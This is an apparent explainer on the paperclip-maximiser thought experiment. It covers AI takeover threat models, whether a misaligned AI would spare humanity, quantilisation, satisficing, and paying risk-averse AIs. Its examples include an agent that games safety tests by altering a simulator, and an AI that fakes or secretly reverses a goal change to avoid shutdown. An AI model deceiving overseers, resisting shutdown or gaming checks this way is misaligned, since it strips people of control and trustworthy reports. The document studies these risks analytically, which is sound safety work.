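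Their third theorem is more encouraging. It covers an agent that is penalised for straying from a set of harmless starting policies, where a single number controls how hard the agent optimises despite the penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy that needs no more than that many bits, combined with some strength of optimisation, gives a better result than the contemporary value. The only requirement is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. AI developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training early.

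In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. A highly capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger most outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A weaker agent might only fix some faults. The theorem guarantees that a useful middle setting exists, but not that it brings much benefit or that anyone could find it.

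### The price of sparing people

These results don't establish that the agent would kill everyone. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent could take nearly everything in the solar system and still leave people a habitable Earth.

Christiano puts numbers on this objection. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of the gain would come from saving time, because keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion, probably by about a month. The energy in living things is "a rounding error" compared with this delay. He also thinks a powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with the food that person eats.

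Keeping people alive would take such a small share of an AI's resources, Christiano argues, that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, including how fictional characters are treated. He finds it likely that an AI would care at least slightly about the civilisation that made it, one way or the other.

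Soares replies that his argument was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain survive because some people like them. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it became more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals altogether. An AI that did care slightly about something like humans might also replace them with its own improved version of them, which he would not count as sparing them.

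The paperclip maximiser would give up a trillionth of its clips to keep people alive only if living people were likely to bring it more clips than that. The fastest probes in the last section led to about 8 × 10⁴⁷ clips. One trillionth of that is 8 × 10³⁵, which is 400 million times as many as the agent could make from all the Earth's iron. Because its utility is linear, the agent counts those clips in full, however small a share of the total they are. It doesn't have even a slight preference for human survival to weigh against them.

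Christiano's argument is stronger against the wider claim that any AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thinks total indifference is a less likely cause than several others, such as a war between AI systems in which a few days' head start decides who wins, or a fairly weak AI that can't take control safely without killing people. Another commenter estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, but later lowered the estimate. These figures are guesses, and they depend on AI systems' goals, which are assumed in the paperclip story.

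### Whether people could trade with it

People might survive if they had something to trade with the AI. Economists teach that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. For example, a surgeon who types quickly still does well to hire a typist. The surgeon can't rebuild the typist into a better one, but Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.

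The land figures support him on physical work. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts through a working day, while the cropland that feeds the labourer could supply machines with 46 kilowatts. Skilled thinking is worth more than muscle power, but a superintelligence is by definition better at that too. People would be most useful to the agent early on, while it still depended on their mines, power stations and factories.

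Later, the most promising goods might be records of people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens. If each scan needed a kilogram of memory, scans of everyone alive would use about 8 million tonnes of material, enough for 8 × 10¹² clips. If a buyer would give as many clips as the Earth's iron could yield, the agent should keep the scans even if the chance of meeting such a buyer were one in a hundred trillion. Linear utility makes the agent pursue small chances of large gains, which here works slightly in people's favour. It might keep the genomes of other species for the same reason. But the agent can store the records without keeping anyone alive, and a buyer might be satisfied with a small sample.

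An AI that feared other powerful civilisations might also treat life on Earth well to show them that it can be trusted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) raise this possibility in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, which is mainly about a different kind of bargain, in which the AI changes its own goal.

The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it extends the change to the rest of humanity and makes its code easier to read so that people can check it. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by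 the time it is able to.

Bostrom argued that an agent protects its goal, but one of his exceptions applies here, because the AI expects that changing its goal will lead to more paperclips. Suppose it has a 1% chance of surviving with its goal intact, and would then make 2 × 10²⁷ clips. If it changes its goal to serve people as well, it has a 90% chance of surviving and would make half as many. On average, the first plan gives 2 × 10²⁵ clips and the second 9 × 10²⁶. The AI can't just behave better and keep its goal, because the programmers are responding to the goal itself.

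Miller and colleagues say that such a change will probably happen only if the AI expects it to serve its old goal better, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. An AI that was by far the most powerful agent around would not care how others treated it, so it would keep its goal. At the other extreme, intense competition between many equal AIs might force each to give up almost all of its original goal to become a better ally or a more dangerous enemy.

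The AI would prefer to fake the change of goal, and in the story it decides against this only because the risk of being caught is too high. It might also hide a mechanism that would later restore the old goal. Some real changes would also be tricks. For example, a paperclip maximiser that expects enemies gives itself a strong and visible dislike of green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what its old goal required.

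People would also have to choose the form of the new goal carefully. If paperclips and human welfare had equal weight and each earned points at a flat rate, the AI would still put all its resources into whichever earned more points per gram, and that might be paperclips.

The bargain is therefore possible only while the AI is clever enough to offer it and people can read the AI's goal and are still strong enough to enforce the agreement. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage fairly easily, which would make this period short. Miller and colleagues state that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the dangers of AI.

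### Whether it would be afraid of its own successors

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018; listed as published in *AI & Society* in 2026) that a paperclip AI might hold back even without a bargain. He uses an economic model called the jungle, in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every person and can always use more resources ends up with everything. An AI that starts out weak and has to spend resources to gain power also ends up with everything, as long as each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses up.

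Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want all the resources for itself, so the paperclip AI would end up making no clips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on, because it would have the same trouble controlling a stronger AI that people have. It still uses research AIs, which can't take anything from it, and it gets its steel by trading with people, who are no worse off than before.

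This argument fails if the paperclip AI can build a stronger AI that also wants paperclips. Gans defines a control problem as one that arises only when the two AIs have different interests, and the paperclip AI would willingly hand control to a successor that shared its goal. He replies that the successor might not do exactly what its maker intended. For example, it might keep gathering power because it could never be certain that it had enough.

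The successor might not keep the goal, but failure would have to be almost certain to deter an agent whose utility is linear in the number of clips. Suppose the AI could make 10¹² clips by peaceful trade, or 2 × 10²⁷ if a successor took over the Earth and used it for paperclips. Switching on the successor gives more clips on average if the chance that it keeps the goal is above 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The maximiser would therefore take the gamble, although an AI satisfied with a modest number of clips might reasonably refuse it.

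Gans accepts that his result depends on how AI improves itself. The danger would return if an AI could become more powerful while reliably keeping its original goal, and he says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter article for general readers, he concludes that the greater risk is someone deliberately building an AI whose goal is power. Such an AI would have no other goal to protect by limiting its own power.

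## Whether the resulting world would be simple

Losing people and forests would not by itself make the world simple. A maximiser would need mines, power stations, laboratories and spacecraft, and some critics think these would make its world as intricate as ours. They point out that short goals often have elaborate results. Natural selection works by something very like the rule "leave many offspring", and it has produced orchids and peacocks. In pursuit of the goal "win at go", people have spent centuries on the theory of the game and written elaborate programs to play it.

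Complicated values can also lead to a simple world. An alien might have all the values of a typical person, plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. As long as he cannot do this, he lives much like anyone else. If he hands his values to a superintelligence, it fills the universe with one repeated pattern, even though his values are slightly more complicated than ours.

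People may resemble this alien more than they realise. Suppose a woman wants five close friends, a garden and as many happy moments as possible, and these values simply add up. With a galaxy's resources, she would spend a negligible share on the friends and the garden, and the rest on happy moments. But if happy moments meant nothing to her without friends, leaving out the friends would ruin the result, even though they need so few resources.

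Participants in the dispute about paperclips conflate three claims: that the best final arrangement is uniform, that the history leading up to it would be uniform, and that such a world would contain nothing of value. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

### The best final arrangement

A paperclip maximiser's factories and laboratories are consistent with the claim that the best arrangement is uniform. If the agent had a button that turned all the matter within reach directly into durable clips, it would press it and never build a factory. It builds a civilisation only because no such button exists, and it keeps each part only until it finds something better.

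Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes the same point about an agent that cares only about happiness. Free people are often happier, but a powerful agent would do better with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness than by protecting freedom. To argue that a paperclip maximiser would keep science or friendship, one would therefore have to show that nothing else would help more to make paperclips, not just that science or friendship would help.

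The best arrangement might still be irregular in places. The agent would probably leave its clips near the stars that supplied the metal, so a full description of their positions would include a map of the stars. It might also keep repair machines scattered among the clips. These exceptions are small, and the claim holds for any objective that meets the conditions set out earlier, such as a fixed score for each clip.

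### How long the busy period would last

Not all of the world's history would be uniform, unless the agent finds something like the button. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun describes a civilisation with large-scale science and engineering, missions to other planets, and perhaps play and art if creative thought needed them. Its agents might all run the same software and cooperate almost perfectly, or the system might keep agents with different software so that rival approaches could compete. Arun thinks lasting partnerships and communities might follow, along with something that worked like love, tribalism or hatred.

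By the earlier estimates, heat alone could make taking the Earth apart last between 65,000 and 650,000 years. The longer figure is over a hundred times the length of recorded history, but if the finished clips then lasted a trillion years, the dismantling would take up less than a millionth of the total time. Work would continue somewhere for billions of years, because the most distant galaxies within reach are billions of light years away, but far behind the frontier there would be little except finished clips.

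Research might prolong the busy period. Yudkowsky expected the agent to think less as discoveries became less valuable, but a comment on *Complex value systems are required to realize* objects that the agent could not explore first and exploit later. Learning how to expand through the galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments are so large. This is a fair objection to separating the two phases neatly, but what the agent learns about settling galaxies is useful only while some remain unsettled, so this kind of exploration would end with the expansion.

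Mathematics need not give the agent endless work. Some classes of problem have no general method of solution, but the agent needs answers only in the particular cases that affect paperclips. It can often avoid the hard ones, just as an engineer can choose a bridge design whose stresses are easy to calculate.

Games provide some evidence that variety declines as players approach perfection. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied cycles, which are sets of strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. They proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with few cycles among the weakest and strongest strategies and many in between. They proved this for a wide class of games and tested it on nine real ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in data from human players.

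The comparison has limits. Variety does not always disappear at the highest level of skill, since perfect play in rock, paper, scissors uses all three options equally. A small number of strategies may also each be very intricate. But the results count against the assumption that greater skill always brings greater variety. Similarly, people who race to finish video games sometimes find a glitch that skips most of the game. Finding it can take years of ingenuity, and afterwards every serious competitor uses it.

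### Whether the machines would drift from the goal

Arun thinks the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing paperclip production. Without one, a machine that used slightly more energy to copy itself and slightly less to make paperclips would leave more descendants. Such machines would eventually dominate, and paperclip production would become vestigial.

This kind of selection would have little effect while the agent was still growing, because loyal machines would already be putting everything into growth. The danger would begin when they switched to making clips. In the earlier factory model, the final stretch of production lasts 1/r years, during which a lineage that kept copying itself would multiply by e, or about 2.7. If one machine in a million were disloyal at the switch, fewer than three in a million would be disloyal at the end. But an agent that had to look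 after its clips for a trillion years would have a much harder problem. A lineage that doubled every year could go from one in a million to equal numbers in 20 years, and it could get plenty of steel from the finished clips.

It is less clear that a disloyal lineage would arise. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that copying and competition are not enough to produce complex adaptations. The machines must also vary substantially, the variation must affect how fast they reproduce, their descendants must inherit it faithfully, and all this must continue through many generations. He relies on Price's equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

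change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is small when either hardly varies. Designers could keep variation small by encrypting the building instructions, so that changing one bit would scramble them all. Yudkowsky imagines an inherited assembly fault that cuts a machine's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faulty line would need about 100 million generations to double its share of the population, but after only 266 doublings a single machine would have as many descendants as there are atoms in the visible universe.

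One reader replied that selection can matter without producing anything complex. If a single machine lost the circuit that made it stop copying itself, that one mutation could be enough for its descendants to spread. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also warns that a fault can spread while the blueprint stays the same, because a badly built robot arm may build other arms with the same fault. So the possibility of selection does not tell us how strong it would be, as *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about competition between AI systems, argues in reply to the claim that natural selection will make them selfish.

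The agent could also check its copies. If each machine compared a 256-bit fingerprint of its instructions with that of the original, a random error would have about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. The agent could make a million faulty copies at every star in four billion galaxies and still expect to catch them all, if the checking equipment worked.

A fingerprint would not detect every kind of drift. Parts of the agent that learned different things might interpret the goal differently, especially if a new theory of physics forced them to restate it in new terms. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant parts could not quickly settle a disagreement. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different ways AI could go badly, predicts that such delays would split a mind spread across the stars into several minds.

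Even with central control, Arun expects some parts to go rogue, as cells become cancerous, and a few to survive where removing them would use more resources than tolerating them. A maximiser would accept a parasite that took a small, fixed amount of steel. It would have a strong reason to destroy one that could keep multiplying, because it would eventually lose far more to the parasite than it would use by acting early.

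Research on alien space probes gives a rough idea of what might happen if rogue machines did get established. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, supposes that some probes mutate into predators that take the others apart for material. For a single star, his equations are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = b′RP − d′P,

where R is the number of original probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. The originals copy themselves at rate b, the star can support K of them, and predators destroy them at a rate set by d. The predators' growth and death rates are b′ and d′. In a test with K at 20, the numbers swing up and down before settling at about 1,000 originals and 430 predators. When Forgan simulated 500 stars, the two kinds typically coexisted, either in balance or in continuing cycles. In one run they took 200 to 400 million years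 to settle.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predators could never overtake and wipe out probes that were still spreading outwards, although predators arising in enough places might contain them. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that mutation and selection could produce many species of probe.

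These models make a lasting ecosystem of machines seem possible, but Forgan's simulations begin with both kinds of probe already present, so they do not show how likely predators are to appear. In his simulations, the original probes can also regrow at each star indefinitely, but a paperclip maximiser would be using up the material they needed.

### Rivals, decay and uncertainty

The short story *The Last Paperclip* defends the idea that a maximiser's world could be interesting. In the story, a paperclip AI fights a long war with an AI that protects people, and it cannot win completely while a single self-copying enemy probe survives. Distant parts of the paperclip AI sometimes fight each other over which probe design is best. When the raw material runs out, the probes turn each other into paperclips, usually sparing whichever of a pair has made more, until the last one takes itself apart.

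Readers disagreed about this ending. One thought probes that put survival before paperclips would kill the others and begin a new cycle of life. Another answered that evolution can stall or die out, and that everything might be paperclips after only a few generations.

A rival of similar strength could prevent the final stage. The agent would need weapons and computers to defend its paperclips, so it would keep as much of its matter in those forms as the rivalry required, which might be most of it. Both sides would gain by dividing the matter and disarming, but the busy period might continue until each could check that the other had complied.

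Decay would have a smaller effect. In the earlier example, repair machines took up about 0.1% of the agent's material, so the world would be almost entirely paperclips but never finished.

The agent could never be certain that it had no undiscovered enemies, so it would probably keep some telescopes and weapons too. But it would judge each gram of this machinery by how many clips it expected the gram to save. The first telescope might save an enormous number and the billionth almost none, so uncertainty justifies keeping some of the machinery but not all of it.

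The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know when the world will end. Suppose its factories grow at rate r a year and the risk of a disaster that would end everything is h a year. Waiting one more year multiplies the expected number of clips by e^(r−h). If r stays larger than h, waiting always looks better than starting, so the agent never makes a clip. But once the factories run out of matter to grow with, waiting only adds risk, so the agent starts making clips.

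### Whether any of it would have value

An automated car plant running at night is intricate, but few people would think a trillion of them would make the universe better. The amount of machinery in the maximiser's world therefore does not determine whether anything there would be valuable.

Arun's best argument is the comparison with evolution, in which an equally narrow command to replicate led to consciousness, friendship and music. But evolution does not plan. It kept whatever helped a lineage reproduce and could not search for a more efficient substitute. A superintelligence could compare play with other ways of getting new ideas, and drop it if a calculation worked better. Evolution also does not maximise a total for the whole world. Each lineage spreads its own genes, often harming others, whereas the maximiser's machines all work to increase the number of paperclips.

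The variety might also be a kind that people don't much value. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that changing the colour of a few pixels does not make a familiar video game new. He imagines aliens with no desire for novelty who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game for ever. People might likewise see little novelty in a billion mines, each adapted to a slightly different asteroid.

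Consciousness probably matters more than variety. *Varieties of Doom* judges possible successors to humanity by a standard taken from Yudkowsky, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". The essay's guess is that AI successors would have about an 80% chance of being conscious, and a lower chance the more they rely on searching through possible plans. It also predicts that AIs would mind losing each other's work, though human grief goes well beyond that. It values a successor species' future at perhaps 70% of a human one and accepts some risk of such a species replacing humanity, but not the risk of a paperclip maximiser doing so.

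If some of the maximiser's workers were conscious, even a short busy period could contain an enormous amount of experience. One conscious worker at each of 4 × 10²⁰ stars for 1,000 years would add up to 4 × 10²³ years of experience. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 40 years each, that is 100 billion times the 4 × 10¹² years of experience in all of human history. It is still far less than the same stars could have supported over a trillion years.

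Any experience the agent's workers have need not be good. An agent that counts only paperclips has no reason to make its workers happy, and if something like fear or pain made them more careful, it would have a reason to build that into them. The claim that its world would contain nothing of value is therefore much less secure than the claim about the best final arrangement, and a world of suffering workers might be worse than an empty one.

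## Caps, diminishing returns and milder optimisation

The paperclip maximiser takes planets apart because its objective always favours more paperclips. An obvious remedy is to cap the number of clips or make each further clip worth less. A more radical change would be to build an agent that doesn't look for the best plan.

### One million paperclips

Suppose the goal is exactly one million paperclips, so that a world with that many scores 1 and any other world scores 0. A million one-gram clips take a tonne of steel, which the agent could buy. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the agent would still keep using resources. It can never be completely sure that it has a million clips, since it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. It has no other use for its resources, so it uses them to become more certain. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of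 the chapter, gives the same argument for an agent that wants only ten.

Suppose the agent has made its clips and is 99.9% sure of the count, so its expected utility is 0.999. Each time it recounts them and corrects any mistake it finds, it halves the remaining chance of error. The first recount raises expected utility to 0.9995 and the second to 0.99975. After ten recounts, the chance of error is about one in a million, and after forty it is about one in a quadrillion. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the agent loses nothing by counting again, so another recount is always better than stopping. Once its scales and cameras can reveal no more, it has a reason to build better ones.

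However, all the recounts together can add at most 0.001, so a small risk can outweigh their benefit. If each recount had a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the result, for example by starting a fire, the agent would stop after the nineteenth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that an agent that wanted at least one paperclip would take over the world to check on it only if doing so had almost no downside. Suppose an agent wants only a million clips and is already 99.9% sure of having them. If people would melt down the clips after a failed takeover, the agent should try only if it is more than 99.9% sure of success. An agent with the same million clips, but whose utility is linear in the number of clips, would risk them all for any chance above 5 × 10⁻²² of turning the Earth's iron into clips.

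Restraint is even easier for an agent that also wants other things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world to verify the paperclip would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction, so they stay with their family and accept slightly more doubt about whether the paperclip exists. But an agent that could take over without risk, and without giving up anything else it wanted, would still do so for a tiny gain in certainty.

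A deadline can remove the reason for endless checking. Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering power first would delay the milk, but after delivering it, the AI could still spend centuries checking that it had. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the AI does in the eleventh minute can affect its score. The deadline protects people only if the AI can't do much harm in ten minutes. The goal also doesn't cover what the AI's machines do after the deadline, so someone else has to be able to switch them off.

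A yearly quota of clips again gives the agent a long future to protect. It has a reason to avoid drastic steps that might provoke people and endanger next year's clips, but it also has a lasting reason to stop people from shutting it down.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose an agent with diminishing returns divides 100 tonnes of metal between x tonnes of paperclips and y tonnes of statues, and maximises

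3 ln x + ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. A little extra metal adds utility at a rate of 3/x per tonne if it goes into clips and 1/y if it goes into statues. If one rate is higher, the agent gains by moving metal to that use, so the two rates are equal at the best split. This makes x three times y, and the agent produces 75 tonnes of clips and 25 tonnes of statues. With flat rates, it would have made only clips.

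The split is 75 to 25 for any budget, so both things exist however powerful the agent becomes. Anything missing from the formula, such as a forest, still gets nothing. The logarithm also doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to acquire resources, because it has no upper limit. Doubling the budget always adds 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 points, whether the agent starts with 100 tonnes or a galaxy.

A bounded utility function does have a ceiling. One example is

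1 − e^(−x/1,000,000),

where x is now the number of clips. A million clips score about 0.63 and five million about 0.993, while no number of clips quite reaches 1. The agent always prefers more clips, but it soon has very little left to gain.

### A small linear term

A bounded objective stops limiting the agent's use of resources if the agent also has a slight, unlimited interest in something else. Suppose the agent scores one-gram clips by the bounded formula above, and each gram of staples adds a trillionth of a point. At first, a gram of metal is worth a million times as much as a clip as it is as staples. The value of the next clip falls as clips accumulate, and after about 13.8 million clips, or just under 14 tonnes, it drops below a trillionth of a point, so every further gram goes into staples. If the agent could turn the whole Earth into staples, it would gain 6 × 10¹⁵ points from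 them, compared with less than one point from all the clips.

Shrinking the linear term delays the switch very little. If a gram of staples adds 10⁻³⁰ points, the agent switches to staples after making about 55 tonnes of clips. But turning the rest of the Earth into staples would then add only about 0.006 points, so those 55 tonnes of clips provide more than 99% of the utility available on the planet.

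Carlsmith argues that an agent like this has different incentives from a linear one, even though it still has a use for everything else. Suppose it can get 99% of its possible utility by cooperating with people, and the last 1% only by seizing everything. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try only when its chance of success is above 99%. By contrast, if people offer a linear agent a billionth of all resources, it should try to seize everything whenever its chance of success is above one in a billion. In this example, the linear term determines what the agent does with spare resources, but the bounded term has more influence on whether it fights for them.

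Whether a linear term is small depends on how much the agent can reach. Even at 10⁻³⁰ points per gram, the iron that the fastest probes could collect from other galaxies (about 8 × 10⁴⁷ grams by the earlier estimate) would be worth 8 × 10¹⁷ points. An agent with a realistic chance of getting that iron would behave much like one with a linear objective.

### Accepting any good-enough plan

An agent with a capped or bounded objective still chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. The economist Herbert Simon described an alternative called satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a chosen standard. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for a better one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) emphasises that satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimising with less computation, because its target is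 a range of acceptable outcomes and the chooser behaves differently once inside that range.

A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of producing a million clips can stop without recounting them. But the standard doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. Ordering the clips from a supplier meets the standard, and seizing every steelworks on Earth might too. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on its search order. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing work on a related method, mentions the common objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising can be a very effective way to meet a standard.

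The standard also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that a simple model of choice never stops exploring if its satisfaction level is too high. The model is far simpler than an agent that plans and builds things, but a paperclip satisficer that required near-certainty could have the same problem, since only extreme plans might meet its standard.

### Quantilisation

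In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation, a method that makes extreme plans unlikely. The designers choose a set of actions they trust and give each a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1, the agent just imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to the trusted set.

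The method never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent chose without ranking.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 equally likely plans, which produce 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 boxes of paperclips. The most productive plan also poisons a river and does $1 million of damage, which the agent's utility function ignores. The other plans are harmless.

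| Fraction q | Plans the agent chooses among | Average output (boxes) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 950.5 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

With q at 0.1, the agent gives up about 5% of the maximum output and avoids 99% of the maximum harm. It gives up much more when good plans are rare. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent with q at 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To make it choose the cure reliably, the designers would have to set q at one in a million, and the limit on harm would then be a million times the baseline.

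Drawing N actions from the trusted set and taking the best is simpler than quantilisation and, according to the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers*, almost as good. The post presents Taylor's optimality theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour. Roughly, the theorem is that no method can offer a better guarantee than quantilisation if designers know only that the trusted set's average harm is limited.

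The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted set is. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. With q at 0.1, an agent that makes ten separate choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the people it imitates to carry out a particular harmful sequence.

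*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. When agents were trained to maximise those rewards, a car rewarded for being further to the right stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers did better than these agents at all three intended tasks. Compared with simple imitation of human play, quantilisation clearly helped only with the hopping robot and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

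The theory offered a guarantee for only one of these tasks, Pinball. Carey shows that quantilisation has no guarantee if the stated reward can understate an action's true value without limit. Large hidden benefits in some human demonstrations could then offset large hidden harms in others, so the average would look safe even though the ranking might select mostly harmful demonstrations.

### Paying an agent with limited wants

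An agent with diminishing returns may accept bargains that a linear maximiser would refuse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources and then paying them to cooperate. The paper's example utility function, 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars, has the same bounded form as the clip formula above.

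Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Taking over has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5, so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

The AI with diminishing returns would need a payment of about $394 in present value, which Thornley and MacAskill convert to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If its returns diminished 10,000 times more slowly, it would need about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable. An AI with linear utility would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain that people would pay.

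No payment works if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect the proposal to help most with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their real goals or do safety research. More risk aversion is not always better, because an AI that cared too little about larger sums might try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394.

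A linear interest in something else would be a problem here too. Thornley and MacAskill consider paying an AI in points that people control, which would be very cheap. But if the AI also wanted paperclips without limit, it might rebel to get them, no matter how its interest in points diminished. They prefer to train risk aversion about real resources, because they conjecture that an AI that understands what resources can buy would then need terminal goals that fit this caution. The calculation shows that a suitable agent would accept the bargain, but not that anyone can build one. In early tests, language models that learned caution with small sums carried it over only imperfectly to enormous ones.

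Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post by Alex Mallen, makes a similar proposal for AIs that have picked up an unintended but modest desire. Mallen compares giving such an AI what it wants to feeding someone who is hungry. He argues that the desire is not dangerous in itself, but becomes so if getting around the developers is the best way to satisfy it. The proposal is meant to reduce the AI's incentive to rebel, and it doesn't apply to the standard paperclip maximiser, because nobody could satisfy its desire.

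### The post-growth case for satisficing

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw on post-growth economics to argue for satisficing. Post-growth economics rejects the pursuit of growth in national income as a goal for wealthy countries. They think training AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would encourage it to pursue growth at people's expense. They use "satisficing" to mean meeting several thresholds at once, where success on one can't make up for failure on another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which combines minimum standards for human needs with upper limits on environmental damage.

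Requiring a plan to meet a threshold on every measure is stricter than accepting any plan that produces enough clips. A plan that starved people or overheated the planet would fail, however well it did on the other measures. Some harmful plans could still pass, since an agent could sacrifice anything that no threshold covered. An agent whose goal was to make the probability of meeting every threshold as high as possible would also have reason to keep using resources to check that it had met them.

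O'Neill and colleagues find a paperclip-style disaster harder to imagine from an AI tasked with reaching the Doughnut than from one tasked with maximising national income. The comparison is reasonable, but they offer no experiment or theorem showing that a powerful AI with the first goal would be safe. They also propose legal limits on the energy and computing power that AI can use. Such limits could restrain an agent whatever its goal, as long as people could still enforce them.

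## From paperclips to objectives that are almost right

Nobody intends to build a paperclip maximiser, so the example would have little practical interest if paperclips were the only bad goal. Yudkowsky and others draw a much wider conclusion from it, that almost any objective short enough to write down would end about as badly, however good it sounded. Getting there takes four premises:

1. People value many different things for their own sake.
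2. No short rule picks out all of these things.
3. If a very powerful agent's objective omits even one of them, the resulting world can lose nearly all its value.
4. Future AI systems will pursue their objectives hard enough for this to happen.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) defends a strong version of the conclusion. He writes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits its goals from human morality in reliable detail. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if something that values it works to create it, just as paperclips appear only because the maximiser makes them.

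### Why a good objective might have to be long

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a powerful AI could have a bad goal. If a good goal could be specified in hardly more words than diamond, designers could write it down instead. Arbital uses "complexity of value" for the claim that they can't, because an AI that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people would need a great deal of information about what they value. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is one attempt to calculate how much.

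The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A single entry can also take a lot of explaining. In Arbital's example, a designer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the designer rejects this, the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a convincing simulation. The designer explains that the person's relationships have to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the designer's answers adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

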